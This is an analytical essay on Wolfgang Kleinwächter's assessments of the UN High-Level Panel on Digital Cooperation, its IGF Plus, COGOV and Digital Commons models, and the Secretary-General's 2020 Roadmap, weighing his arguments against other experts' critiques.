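# Wolfgang Kleinwächter on the UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation and the Secretary-General's Roadmap

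## What dispute did the UN panel enter, and what did Kleinwächter expect of it?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 20-member High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018 to advise on how governments, companies, civil society and technical experts should work together on digital technology. The panel, chaired by Melinda Gates of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and Jack Ma of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, reported in June 2019. By then, people had been arguing for more than fifteen years about whether governments should settle the rules for the internet by negotiating with one another (the multilateral view) or work them out together with business, civil society and technical experts (the multistakeholder view).

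Wolfgang Kleinwächter, professor emeritus at the University of Aarhus in Denmark, has long been involved in this dispute. According to the author note to CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2019*, he sat on the board of ICANN from 2013 to 2015, was special ambassador for the NetMundial Initiative from 2014 to 2016, and belonged to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. ICANN is the private non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. The NetMundial Initiative took its name from a 2014 meeting in São Paulo that produced a declaration of principles for internet governance, and the Global Commission drafted norms of behaviour in cyberspace for states and companies. Kleinwächter favours the multistakeholder model and has helped to build it, so he comments on the UN as a participant.

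### The quarrel and the Tunis compromise

The dispute came to a head at the UN World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. China wanted "governmental leadership" of the internet. The United States wanted "private sector leadership", even though the US government was the only one with a say in authorising changes to the root zone file, the master list that tells computers where to find every top-level domain such as .com or .de. In Geneva the two sides could not even agree on what "internet governance" meant, so they asked Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, to set up a working group and postponed the argument for two years.

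The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, business and civil society, including Kleinwächter, who took part as equals and in a personal capacity. Its chairman, Nitin Desai, called it "an experiment that worked" in *Reforming Internet Governance*, a 2005 book by its members. In his chapter of the book, Kleinwächter asked whether the internet's root needed governmental oversight. The group defined internet governance as governments, companies and civil society, "in their respective roles", drawing up and applying "shared" principles, rules, programmes and decision-making procedures that shape how the internet develops and is used. This definition was acceptable to those who wanted everyone involved in decisions, because it called decision-making "shared", and also to governments that saw deciding as their own role, because it mentioned "respective roles".

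The members did not agree on oversight, and they gave the summit four models. One would have replaced the US Commerce Department's role with a Global Internet Council, anchored in the UN, to which ICANN would answer. Another created no new oversight body. A third gave governments the lead in an International Internet Council for matters touching national interests, and the fourth divided the work among three bodies. The group did recommend a new forum for discussion, which accompanied all four models.

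In the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), governments copied the definition unchanged into paragraph 34. In paragraph 35 they declared policy authority over internet-related public policy to be "the sovereign right of States". Kleinwächter sets this against paragraph 68, where governments recognised the need to develop public policy "in consultation with all stakeholders". He treats the two paragraphs as linked, so that consultation limits sovereignty. This reading is generous, because neither paragraph refers to the other and consultation does not give stakeholders a vote. The rest of paragraph 68 concerns equality among governments, presumably with the special position of the United States in mind. Paragraph 69 applies the phrase "on an equal footing" only to governments, although the working group had used it for all stakeholders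 in the forum.

The forum became the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting open to everyone. Its mandate lets it discuss almost anything and, "where appropriate", make recommendations. But under paragraph 77 it has no oversight function and its process is non-binding, because a forum with power to decide would have been close to the oversight body that Washington refused to accept. According to CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report*, the US had announced just before the group reported that it would not surrender control of the root zone file. The Internet Democracy Project's *Unlocking enhanced cooperation* argues that the forum, together with a vague promise of "enhanced cooperation" between governments, appeased both camps without explicit consensus on substance.

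*Towards a Global Framework for Cyber Peace and Digital Cooperation* (Kleinwächter, Kettemann and colleagues, 2019) gives a kinder account, in which the forum was meant to be a space for discussion that would help decision-makers find solutions in the institutions with a mandate to decide. The two accounts are compatible, since the bargain explains why negotiators could sign, while Kleinwächter and his co-editors describe how people then used the forum.

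### The Panel's mandate

Guterres announced the Panel on 12 July 2018, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018), though Kleinwächter later put it in June. The members named in the press release, which Intellectual Property Watch reprinted in *UN Launches High-Level Panel On Digital Cooperation* (2018), included ministers from Norway, Botswana and the United Arab Emirates, the economist Jean Tirole, and Vint Cerf of Google, one of the internet's designers. Kleinwächter knew at least two of the people involved. Marina Kaljurand, a member of the Panel, chaired the Global Commission on which he sat, and Jovan Kurbalija, one of the two directors of the Panel's secretariat, had served with him on the working group of 2004–2005.

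The terms of reference, annexed to the Panel's report and posted online by the Internet Governance Forum (*Annexes*, 2019), gave the Panel nine months to identify good practices and gaps, outline major trends, raise awareness among policymakers and the public, and recommend "effective, inclusive, accountable systems of digital cooperation". The Panel also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and "fully respect" UN structures and the prerogatives of states, industry and the technical community, which left it little room to tell any of them to give something up. Its standing was also modest, since its work was to be an independent contribution to public debate that would support member states in their own consultations.

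The Panel met in New York in September 2018 and in Geneva in January 2019. The Panel and its secretariat also received 167 written submissions and were in contact with more than 4,000 people from 104 states. The governments that paid for the work included China but not the United States.

### What Kleinwächter asked of it

Kleinwächter published his assessment on 13 September 2018, shortly before the panel's first meeting, on CircleID, a site for commentary on internet policy. The Global Commission posted it on its own site two weeks later.

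In Kleinwächter's account, internet governance in 2003 was a technical issue with some political implications, and the fight was between ICANN and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, over names and addresses. By 2018 it had become "a political issue with a technical component". It now included cyberweapons, digital trade, privacy and free expression, and the key players included bodies such as NATO, the G20 and the World Trade Organization, which had previously had little or nothing to do with the internet. He cites, among other evidence, the growth in users from under half a billion to over four billion. The first number looks too low, since the working group he sat on counted close to a billion users in 2004, but his point does not depend on it.

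Kleinwächter saw this as a problem of organisation, because soldiers, trade negotiators, police and human rights lawyers each have their own rules and institutions, yet a measure in one field now affects the others. His example is the EU's data protection regulation, which was meant to protect privacy but also disrupted business models and the daily work of law enforcement. Since no single community could manage all this, he wanted to drop what he called the "senseless battles" between multilateralism and multistakeholderism. He saw room for both treaties between governments and open collaboration, provided both respected international law and human rights.

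Kleinwächter expected the UN to act as a facilitator. He relied on Guterres, who had told the Munich Security Conference in February 2018 that he sought no leadership role for the UN and offered it as a platform. Kleinwächter thought a panel suited this role well because it could draw on the UN's authority without being bound by its rules of procedure.

Precedent showed that an expert group could change what governments accept. Annan had said in 2004 that governance need not follow "the traditional way, for something that is so very different", and the mixed working group had proposed a definition that governments adopted word for word. Kleinwächter also credits the IGF with preparing two later successes: the NetMundial principles of 2014 and the 2016 transfer of stewardship over key ICANN functions from the US government to an international community of users and experts. The US government,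 however, already held the power it transferred in 2016 and could choose to give it up.

Kleinwächter advised the Panel to be brief. He thought high-level commissions had already produced plenty of reports, "all the cards are on the table", and the implications needed no more study. In his view, a short report with clear and simple messages could frame the debates of the 2020s. Otherwise the Panel risked producing another document that would disappear into the UN archives. The working group had taken this approach, with a short main report and a separate background report for the detail. But Guterres had also asked the Panel to outline trends, gaps and good practices, which meant writing much of the survey that Kleinwächter thought superfluous.

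He also overlooked, or at least underplayed, how far the Panel meant to go beyond his own field. In October 2018 Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that the Panel was "moving beyond internet governance", on the grounds that AI and blockchain were not necessarily internet matters. Kleinwächter told the same outlet that the Panel could help push a more holistic approach, but by that he still meant a wider internet policy.

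One argument in the September article rests partly on a mistake. Kleinwächter introduces Melinda Gates as coming "from the Microsoft Foundation", and he repeats this in the January Outlook and in a German article that spring. She co-chaired the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which is separate from Microsoft. He finds it interesting that both co-chairs had links to corporations with relevant projects. Microsoft was campaigning for a "Digital Geneva Convention" against cyberwar, and Alibaba was promoting an electronic trade platform. The observation is correct for Ma, Alibaba's executive chairman, but Gates's link was a family tie through her husband Bill, Microsoft's co-founder, which is poor evidence of what she would bring to the Panel. Her statement in the press release was about access for the poorest. The themes listed in the terms of reference, including inclusive finance, employment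 and trade, fit a development foundation and an online retailer rather well. Cyberwar is not on the list, although the list was not meant to be exhaustive.

### How far the precedent reaches

Kleinwächter writes that governments accepted the working group's proposal in 2005 because there was "no reasonable alternative on the negotiation table" and heads of state preferred easily achieved results to admitting defeat.

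This is fair for the definition, but less so for the rest of the bargain. The subcommittee that negotiated the internet chapter in Tunis started with proposals from nine delegations and regional groups for a single section of it, according to its report to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). Governments set up none of the new oversight councils in the group's models, and the outcome came closest to the model that left oversight alone. Governments took a definition that each could read in its own way and a forum without powers from the experts. These were worth having, and the definition has lasted. CENTR's *What is Internet Governance?* notes that the UN's 20-year review of WSIS reaffirmed it in 2025. But this shows that an expert group can change the terms governments use, which is much less than changing who makes the decisions.

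The Panel also worked under different conditions from the 2005 working group. Governments had requested the working group's report, and five months after it came out they met at a summit where failure would have been public. Guterres convened the Panel, and no negotiation was scheduled to take up its report. The Tunis Agenda was not due for review until 2025.

In 2019 governments had many alternatives to the Panel, as Kleinwächter's own writing shows. The CircleID Outlook counts more than half a dozen commissions, panels and review teams due to report that year. The UN was also starting two groups on cybersecurity with fairly similar mandates, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. At an IGF discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Internet governance and digital cooperation*, he counted nearly a dozen governmental bodies with power to make decisions about the internet.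 A government that disliked the Panel's ideas could turn to one of these instead, or do nothing without visible consequences.

Kleinwächter mentions a closer and less encouraging precedent early in the September article but does not assess it. A UN working group on "enhanced cooperation", the promise left over from Tunis, had ended without consensus in January 2018. It too had brought state and non-state members together on an equal footing. He credits this mixed membership with the breakthrough of 2005, but it did not produce agreement when the UN tried it again on much the same dispute.

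### Innovative multilateralism and the "New Deal"

By January 2019 Kleinwächter was describing the dispute differently, as one between "innovative multilateralism" and "neo-nationalistic unilateralism". He took the first phrase from Emmanuel Macron's speech at the Paris IGF two months earlier. Macron wanted states to cooperate with each other and to involve companies and civil society. He rejected both an internet left entirely to run itself and one walled off and monitored by authoritarian states. Kleinwächter used the second phrase for governments that no longer believed in common global arrangements and passed their own laws on data storage, content and cybersecurity. His test case was the Paris Call, a French-led declaration on security in cyberspace. Every EU government and companies such as Microsoft, Google and Facebook had signed it, but China, Russia and the United States had not.

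The Outlook is more pessimistic than the September account, and it again counts against the precedent. In 2003 China and the United States disagreed about how to run the internet together, but the Outlook places both in the camp that would rather act without constraints.

Kleinwächter's answer was a "New Deal". It would leave the Tunis Agenda, the "old deal", in place and add a further layer on top, and he wanted the process to begin well before the 2025 review. He filled in the outline that spring. Kleinwächter (2019), in *Regeln fürs Internet*, proposed four elements:

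- a digital peace plan, with norms of behaviour for states and others and limits on a cyber arms race;
- a digital Marshall Plan to bring the next billion people online and allow fair and free trade in data;
- an understanding on how to apply existing human rights online;
- guidelines for internet protocols and for the algorithms behind connected devices and artificial intelligence.

Kleinwächter wanted negotiations to continue in the many places where they were already happening, with a "political protocol" to make their results compatible, much as the internet's technical protocol lets separate networks exchange data. He did not want one central treaty like the Law of the Sea convention or the Paris climate agreement.

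The analogy is attractive, but networks adopted the technical protocol because being connected was worth more to them than being alone, and Kleinwächter had just described three great powers that doubted this was true in politics. Jānis Kārkliņš, the Latvian diplomat who had presided over the preparations for the Tunis summit, replied under the Outlook that he could not imagine a unified or centralised New Deal. He expected voluntary commitments that each party would join at its own pace. Kleinwächter's spring version is similar. It contains no means of bringing in the unwilling, and he placed his hopes in Europe, where the IGF was to meet again in November 2019, in Berlin.

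## What did the panel propose, and how did Kleinwächter judge its three models?

The Panel presented its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in New York on 10 June 2019. Jovan Kurbalija of its secretariat summarised the five sets of recommendations in the volume that Kleinwächter and colleagues edited for that November's IGF in Berlin:

- By 2030 every adult should have affordable access to digital networks and to digital financial and health services. A new platform should help people share digital public goods and pool data.
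- Regional and global help desks should advise governments, companies and civil society on digital policy.
- The UN should review how existing human rights agreements apply to new technologies, social media companies should respond to concerns about abuses, and people should remain accountable for what autonomous systems do.
- Governments and others should agree a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security to support the UN talks already under way.
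- The Secretary-General should consult widely on new machinery for cooperation, perhaps with the help of a technology envoy. The initial goal was a Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation in time for the UN's 75th anniversary in October 2020.

The Panel also invited everyone to commit to a "Declaration of Digital Interdependence". UN News used the phrase in its headline, *UN makes ‘declaration of digital interdependence’, with release of tech report* (2019). William Drake, a Columbia University specialist in internet governance, thought that the milder proposals, for declarations and shared information, might survive the rivalry between states. In CircleID's *Considerations on the High-Level Panel’s “Internet Governance Forum Plus” Model* (2019), he expected more trouble over the new mechanisms, which took up three of the report's 47 pages.

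### The three models

The Panel proposed three models because its members could not agree on one. Marina Kaljurand, who sat on the Panel, wrote afterwards that it had not had time to discuss every topic in full. Some participants thought it would be better to strengthen existing agencies, according to the Panel's text (posted online by EuroDIG, the European forum on internet governance, as *Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation*). The Panel offered the models as starting points for consultation.

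IGF Plus would keep the annual forum and build on it. An Advisory Group, which the Secretary-General could appoint for three-year terms, would prepare the meetings and choose a few policy issues to focus on each year. A Cooperation Accelerator would look for groups working on the same problem, bring them together and help to form new coalitions. Its members would come from governments, business, civil society and industry events such as the Mobile World Congress.

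The Policy Incubator is the more ambitious part. If someone reported a gap in regulation, it would check whether an existing rule covered the case. If none did, it would form a group of interested parties to draft a proposal, which governments or other bodies could adopt or ignore. An Observatory and Help Desk would follow trends, collect good practice and refer governments that needed help, for example with a draft law, to someone who could provide it. Governments, international organisations and companies would fund the work through voluntary contributions to a Trust Fund, and the secretariat would be linked to the Secretary-General's office.

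The distributed co-governance architecture, or COGOV, starts from the way engineers make internet standards. Volunteers gather around a problem and publish a solution, which others use if they find it good. The Panel wanted to extend this method to the wider digital economy. Anyone concerned with an issue could form a temporary "digital cooperation network" to design a norm and publish it with a plan for putting it into practice. Longer-lived support platforms would host these networks, find participants and provide resources, but would not control a network's membership or results. A "network of networks" would loosely coordinate the whole system and run an annual forum, a research cooperative and a "norm exchange" to connect the communities involved.

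COGOV separates the design of norms from their enforcement. The networks would produce voluntary norms, which government agencies could turn into regulations or laws for the usual authorities to enforce. A government could therefore join a network without accepting the result in advance, which ought to make joining easier. But a network could also do excellent work that has no effect. The Panel saw a different danger, that the small and rather uniform expert communities of the technical world would dominate COGOV too.

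The Digital Commons Architecture borrows from the treaties on space, climate and the sea, under which states look after certain things in common. Its work would be divided into tracks tied to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that member states set for 2030. A UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multistakeholder forum would lead each track. Working groups would learn from projects, and participants at an annual meeting would discuss the groups' reports, offer guidance and conduct a "soft" review of how people had applied it. A small UN secretariat would service the meeting.

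| | IGF Plus | COGOV | Digital Commons Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All stakeholders, with separate tracks for governments, business and civil society | Anyone who forms or joins a network on an issue | Participants in each track, under a lead organisation |
| Main bodies | Advisory Group, Cooperation Accelerator, Policy Incubator, Observatory and Help Desk | Cooperation networks, support platforms, network of networks | Tracks, annual meeting, small UN secretariat |
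| What it produces | Policy proposals, coordination and advice | Voluntary norms and plans for using them | Guidance and lessons from practice |
| Who pays | Voluntary contributors to the Trust Fund | No full plan; a trust fund to widen participation | Voluntary contributors, perhaps with membership fees for companies |
| Who makes binding decisions | Governments and other existing decision-makers | Government agencies and other authorities | Existing forums with the power to do so |

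The bottom row is much the same in all three columns. The models differ mainly in who starts the work and how close it stays to the UN.

The Panel used a health example to explain the Digital Commons Architecture, noting that AI might help with a global health problem if people pooled reliable data under clear privacy measures, with a common data architecture and compatible standards. The example also helps show how the three models differ, but the details below and the extension to IGF Plus and COGOV are hypothetical. Suppose hospitals in twenty countries want to combine their chest scans to train a system that detects tuberculosis.

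Under the Digital Commons Architecture, the World Health Organization might lead a track. A working group would pool a small number of scans, find out which privacy measures and file formats worked, and report to the annual meeting, where people working on other diseases could adopt the method.

Under IGF Plus, a health ministry might tell the Policy Incubator that it couldn't find a clear rule for sending scans abroad. The Incubator would look through existing data protection rules and, if these weren't enough, form a group to draft a proposal for governments. The Cooperation Accelerator would connect this group with people discussing data flows elsewhere, such as in trade talks.

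Under COGOV, the hospitals, AI companies and patient groups would form a network without having to wait for a ministry or a UN agency. They would write a common consent form and data standard and publish both for others to use. Under any of the three models, a national regulator could still forbid a hospital from sending its scans abroad.

### A good diagnosis and a doubtful therapy

Kleinwächter assessed the report later in June in *The UN Panel on Digital Cooperation*, published on CircleID. He called it "an excellent diagnosis" but doubted whether the therapy would be as good. Some of it seemed to him like reinventing the wheel, although he thought the proposals could shake the stalemate in international politics in the medium term. He found innovation in the nuances of the 47-page report, though the year before he had asked for a short one with simple messages.

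Kleinwächter's doubts were about governments, most of which, he wrote, supported the multistakeholder model "in principle" but ignored it when hard decisions came up. "Which government likes to share its power?" he asked. He saw little chance that the leading cyber powers would soon adopt anything so participatory while they were fighting technology wars. He therefore read the report as an agenda for the 2020s, because he expected the political climate to improve and thought a plan drawn up in bad times could be used then.

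This is a sensible way to treat a proposal that came at a bad time. However, Kleinwächter does not explain what would push the pendulum back. A plan that has to wait also needs enough detail for someone else to pick it up later, and that much detail is hard to fit into three pages.

Kleinwächter was more confident about the Panel's view of treaties, and read it as having made clear that the time of traditional treaties, "negotiated behind closed doors", was over. The Panel's chapter on the models is less definite, since it cites the Law of the Sea convention as a precedent and leaves room for "more binding approaches". Vint Cerf, a member of the Panel, called in his preface to the Berlin volume for "ultimately enforceable international treaties", yet Kleinwächter and colleagues present him in their introduction as wanting solutions that need no treaties. Kleinwächter may have objected mainly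 to the closed doors, because in the essay he wrote with his co-editors, Matthias Kettemann and Max Senges, he accepts that trade in cyberweapons will require a treaty.

He discussed only one of the three models, IGF Plus, in any detail. He wrote that the existing IGF was useful for clarifying issues but had remained a "paper tiger" because there was no way to bring its ideas into negotiations between governments. Those negotiations had also multiplied since 2005, and the people discussing digital trade at the World Trade Organization, autonomous weapons at the UN and privacy at the Human Rights Council had little contact with one another.

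IGF Plus appealed to Kleinwächter because he thought it could solve both problems by connecting discussion to decision and linking the separate negotiations to one another, "probably via liaisons". He also hoped it would open those negotiations to companies, civil society and technical experts. The Policy Incubator and Cooperation Accelerator fit the first two hopes fairly well. But the liaisons are his own addition, and nothing in the Panel's model would give outsiders a place in talks that governments chose to keep closed.

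### The other two models

The June article lists COGOV and the Digital Commons Architecture but does not analyze them. Kleinwächter and his two co-editors go a little further in their joint essay in the Berlin volume. They want to "marry core elements" of the Panel's options, with one system for the internet's core infrastructure and separate arrangements for fields such as health or transport, run by the people working in those fields. The IGF would connect the parts as a clearing house, where people could bring problems and find out who is dealing with them. The arrangements by field look a lot like COGOV's networks or the Digital Commons tracks, but the co-editors do not say which elements they took from which model or compare the models' merits.

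They left that to their contributors. Richard Samans of the World Economic Forum argued that COGOV was already under construction. He pointed to the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and researchers together, to the engineering association IEEE's work on ethical design, and to his own organisation's centres for technology policy, which had nearly 30 government partners. These examples are good evidence that people will form such networks without waiting for permission, but weaker evidence that the networks together form an architecture. Samans himself asked "how and where will the dots be connected". He suggested the IGF could do this, provided it expanded its scope beyond the internet.

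Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, preferred the Digital Commons Architecture, calling it the "most practical and pragmatic option". He described how more than 50 experts from different stakeholder groups helped draft AI principles, which OECD governments then adopted and the G20 drew on a month later. Experts outside government influenced that decision, but they worked within a body whose governments had already agreed to listen to them.

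Wyckoff's essay also complicates Kleinwächter's case for IGF Plus. Wyckoff thought digital policy bodies overlapped partly because countries like to work with partners who resemble them, and he expected this to be hard to stop. If he is right, better liaison would reduce only the overlap that comes from people not knowing what others are doing. Raúl Echeberría, who had served with Kleinwächter on the working group of 2004–2005, saw no need to choose and wanted "a bit of each".

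### Objections to IGF Plus

There were practical reasons to start with the IGF. Kurbalija noted that governments did not want new mandates and that IGF Plus could use the existing mandate from Tunis. The German government, which hosted the Berlin meeting, also backed the idea. Both it and Google helped pay for the Berlin volume.

Drake thought some might see IGF Plus as the most viable model. He noted that the Panel had not explained how anyone would choose the members of the Accelerator or the Incubator, although filling the IGF's existing advisory group had already caused disputes. He said the Accelerator would need people with wide expertise, political skill and enough standing to bring governments together. He also cited an old saying that people want more coordination but resist being coordinated themselves.

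Drake was just as doubtful about the Incubator's search for gaps in regulation. The failed UN working group on enhanced cooperation had spent years arguing over whether there were any gaps. A regulator might not welcome a group from the IGF saying "we hear that you have a gap and are here to help". He thought the Help Desk could grow into a large bureaucracy that duplicated the work of other international organisations. But he liked the idea of a clearing house for information, and credited Kleinwächter with observing years earlier that the IGF already served loosely as one.

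The joint essay avoids some of these difficulties by giving the forum less to do. The IGF would identify a problem, help to frame it and pass it to whoever is best placed to act, such as NATO for a suspected cyberattack or the Internet Engineering Task Force for a new technical standard. Those bodies would later report back so that people at the IGF could review what worked. The forum would stay "neutral" and "non-decision-making" and would need no new mandate. Unlike the Panel's IGF Plus, it would not draft policy. But it would also lack much of what was supposed to turn discussion into decisions, and the bodies it passed problems to would be free not to act.

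Chris Painter, formerly the US State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, observed that foreign, defence and interior ministers seldom came to the IGF. Without them, the forum is poorly placed to link security talks with talks on trade or human rights. Painter suggested seeking them out, which seems more urgent than designing new committees.

Lynn St. Amour, who chaired the IGF's advisory group, thought most of the Panel's ideas for the forum useful but asked who would pay for them. In 14 years, fewer than 25 countries had given money to the IGF, most of them only once or twice, and fewer than 30 companies and other organisations had contributed. She feared that any new framework would meet the same lack of support. This is a serious problem for IGF Plus, whose Trust Fund would again depend on voluntary donations. The joint essay calls for a stronger secretariat but does not say how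 to fund it.

Others, including Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, doubted the whole approach. She wrote that authoritarian governments stay out of multistakeholder processes and benefit when these are "without teeth". She wanted enforcement, and warned that there would soon be "no more big words unused". Her list of such words included "New Deal", the name Kleinwächter had given his own plan.

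Fiona Alexander drew her lesson from the 2016 handover of US stewardship over key ICANN functions, which Kleinwächter counts among the IGF's successes. In her account, the handover took lasting political commitment, willing participants, an agreed problem and a lot of money. Participants held more than 600 meetings and calls for this single, well-defined task, and ICANN put its own costs for developing the proposal at $34.4 million. The Panel's agenda ran from financial services to cybersecurity, so agreeing on the problem would be especially difficult.

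Leonid Todorov, the bluntest critic, was apparently responding to the editors' own paper when he called their model "too late and quite naïve", because it relied on a common internet that leading states did not want. Kleinwächter had already conceded much of this in June, when he gave the Panel's proposals little chance of early adoption. Even Todorov thought stakeholders might turn to some kind of new deal once they saw how much they had lost. The two men disagreed more about whether it was worth drawing up plans in the meantime than about the politics of 2019.

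### Interdependence and the Berlin test

In January 2020, in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2020*, Kleinwächter explained how he understood the Panel's central term, "digital interdependence". He called it "cyberinterdependence" and divided it into three claims: no government can act alone, no stakeholder can act alone, and all internet-related issues are linked.

Taken literally, the claim about governments is false, as Kleinwächter's own article shows. France introduced a digital tax on its own in 2019 because it did not want to wait for an international agreement. The tax angered the United States, and Emmanuel Macron then agreed to end it if governments found a global solution by the end of 2020. Kleinwächter's claim makes more sense if it means that a government that acts alone cannot keep the effects at home or settle the matter by itself. The claim about stakeholders needs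 the same reading, since companies also act alone all the time.

The claim that all issues are linked supports his case for a single forum that connects the silos. Drake, by contrast, wanted to judge AI, blockchain and robotics case by case, and to bring them to the IGF only where they raised clear questions of internet governance. Kurbalija thought the main weakness of IGF Plus was its name, because digital policy had moved beyond the internet, and he suggested "Digital Cooperation Forum" instead. Even if two issues are linked, it may not make sense for the same people to handle both, and Kleinwächter does not address this in his third claim.

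In June he had described the Berlin IGF as a chance to test whether the world was ready for innovation in internet policymaking. He proposed that participants launch a pact there to protect the "public core" of the internet, meaning the routing, naming and other basic systems that everything else depends on. Companies and civil society would sign it alongside governments.

By January he was pleased with the result. Nearly 7,000 people from 161 countries had taken part, half of them online, and the meeting had produced "tangible output as never before". Besides the usual summaries, this output included a resolution from the governmental meeting and another from 160 parliamentarians, the first in the IGF's history. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, had spoken in favour of protecting the heart of the internet as a global public good.

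Kleinwächter did not list the pact among the results or name a negotiation in which governments had used any of the Berlin documents, though only two months had passed. He still wrote of an "existing gap between discussion and decision", and said the Cooperation Accelerator and the Policy Incubator could be the extra layer that closed it. He did not address Drake's questions about who would sit on them or St. Amour's about who would pay.

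## What became of the proposals after the 2020 Roadmap?

Guterres responded to the Panel on 11 June 2020 with the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. By then his officials had contacted member states and more than 300 organisations about the Panel's report, and eight round tables had discussed its recommendations. The round tables' members included governments, UN agencies, campaign groups and companies such as Facebook, Microsoft and Alibaba. The round tables were still discussing which of the three models to choose.

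### What Guterres took from the Panel

The Roadmap has eight areas of action: internet access, digital public goods (open software, data, standards and content), digital inclusion, capacity-building, human rights, artificial intelligence, trust and security, and the arrangements for digital cooperation. In most of them, Guterres promised to measure something, bring people together or promote work already under way. For example, he would help define "affordable" access and gather investors to look for ways to fund rural connections. He also planned an advisory body on AI.

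The Secretary-General saw "momentum" behind IGF Plus but left the consultations open. Without adopting the whole model, he endorsed seven measures for the existing forum in the passage that Kleinwächter cites as paragraph 93. The most important was a "strategic and empowered" high-level body, which would deal with urgent issues, coordinate follow-up and pass the IGF's recommendations to decision-makers. The forum would also get a shorter agenda, ministerial or parliamentary tracks, closer ties to regional, national and youth forums, better-integrated work between meetings, more publicity and a fundraising strategy.

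The Cooperation Accelerator and the Policy Incubator are not on the list, although Kleinwächter had suggested them in January as the missing layer between discussion and decision. Guterres moved the help desk's work from the IGF to a new capacity-building network, with a joint facility led by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Development Programme.

The other two models got only a few lines. Some participants wanted to keep examining them, perhaps to borrow features for IGF Plus, and member states were considering a national or regional pilot of COGOV. Guterres had nothing specific to add about the Digital Commons Architecture. Mandal (2020) wrote in *Can the UN Roadmap on Digital Cooperation Improve our Digital Future?*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, that he "seems to park this core question". UN officials reported no COGOV pilot in their progress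 updates of April 2021 and July 2022. The first update did use COGOV's phrase "network of networks", but as the name for a planned group of organisations that would share advice on digital inclusion rather than design norms.

Guterres planned to appoint the Technology Envoy in 2021. The Envoy would advise the UN's leaders on technology trends, promote digital cooperation and be the "first port of call" for governments, companies and civil society. This description did not give the Envoy authority over other UN agencies.

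### Kleinwächter's defence of a "wishlist"

Kleinwächter welcomed the Roadmap that same month on CircleID. He wrote that Guterres was betting on evolution and was not planning the next "Internet policy revolution". He thought it was a fundamental step for the UN, a 75-year-old organisation of governments, to offer itself as a platform for others. Governments had accepted the Tunis compromise as one for the internet, "not for the world", but the two had since become hard to tell apart.

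He also approved of leaving negotiations such as those on AI ethics at UNESCO in their existing forums. As in his "New Deal", he rejected a single treaty, which he now said would waste time and be out of date before anyone could sign it. He thought "creative networking" among these negotiations was missing.

This was to be the Envoy's job. Kleinwächter wrote that the Envoy would not be an "Internet World President" but could do for politics what the root servers do for the technical internet. Root servers only direct computers to the top-level domains, so the comparison fits the "first port of call" rather well. But computers consult the root servers because they need a common starting point, whereas a trade negotiator can work without consulting a Technology Envoy. Kleinwächter also expected the Envoy to steer the "UN-fleet" through stormy waters with non-state actors on board, which, unlike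 the root servers' task, requires persuasion.

He admitted that the Roadmap might look like a "wishlist" without "teeth and money", but argued that this weakness reflected reality. In his view, there was no "silver bullet", small steps were better than a big jump, and the rest depended on governments and other stakeholders.

This defence is fair as far as enforcement is concerned. A Secretary-General cannot order governments to listen to the IGF, and they would probably have rejected a plan that tried to make them. The defence also holds for proposals that didn't require anyone to give up power. The United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General’s Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021) reports that a UN project to put every school online had mapped over 800,000 schools by March 2021 and connected almost 3,000 in pilots. A year later, according to the United Nations' *Implementing the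 Secretary-General’s Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2022), the project had mapped more than a million schools, and an ITU coalition had collected over $25 billion in pledges for connectivity. The pledges don't show how much was spent, and the schools project was older than the Roadmap, but these were still useful small steps of the kind Kleinwächter had in mind.

The gap between discussion and decision is harder to excuse. Kleinwächter defends the Roadmap by citing governments' reluctance, but that reluctance is largely why the gap exists. Governments can ignore what the IGF produces, and many prefer it that way. If their reluctance also excuses a plan from doing much about the gap, the gap will stay roughly as it was.

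Guterres also had options short of coercion. He could have proposed that UN bodies put IGF recommendations on their agendas and reply to them in writing, which would have left every government free to say no. He could have sought money for the forum from the UN's regular budget. Instead he backed a fundraising strategy, despite the trouble with donors that St. Amour had described. Governments might have refused a budget request in 2020, but making one would at least have tested how far the weakness was due to real constraints rather than caution.

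In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2021*, Kleinwächter was more candid about what was missing. He still called the high-level body and the new tracks "good initiatives" and hoped the Roadmap would counter the pull towards national solutions. But he conceded that the multistakeholder model had "a lot of conceptual weaknesses" and that there was no blueprint for building institutions around it. He did not return to the three rough blueprints the Panel had offered in 2019, and left the job to think tanks, new commissions and "innovative policymakers".

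### The details, from a closed meeting

*Framing the Internet Governance Debate*, published on CircleID in March 2021, set out a more detailed plan. It appeared under Kleinwächter's name but summarises an online meeting of experts held on 19 January with the German government's support. The participants included cyber ambassadors, company representatives and people from ICANN and other technical bodies. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to report what was said but not who said it, so readers cannot tell which points were Kleinwächter's own. Some are familiar, including the warning against using the Law of the Sea as a model.

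The experts suggested condensing the IGF's messages, session reports and chair's summary into a document called "Options for Actions", which government negotiators could then use. They did not want the IGF itself to negotiate. The high-level body would have at most 20 members, with enough standing to act as ambassadors between the forum and the negotiations. The chair of the IGF's existing advisory group and the Technology Envoy would automatically be members. The experts also wanted the volunteer groups that work between IGF meetings to serve as "policy incubators", so the work of the Panel's proposed Incubator would become an extra task for these volunteers.

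The experts said the IGF's output needed a "landing place" in intergovernmental debates, but no intergovernmental body had offered to be one. In the same summary, they complained that governments consult others without clear procedures for how the consultation affects the final decision. "Options for Actions" would have the same defect unless their recipients had to respond.

They unanimously welcomed the plan for an Envoy but feared that the new office in New York would duplicate the work of the IGF secretariat in Geneva. They also wanted to know what would become of the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which was responsible for the forum.

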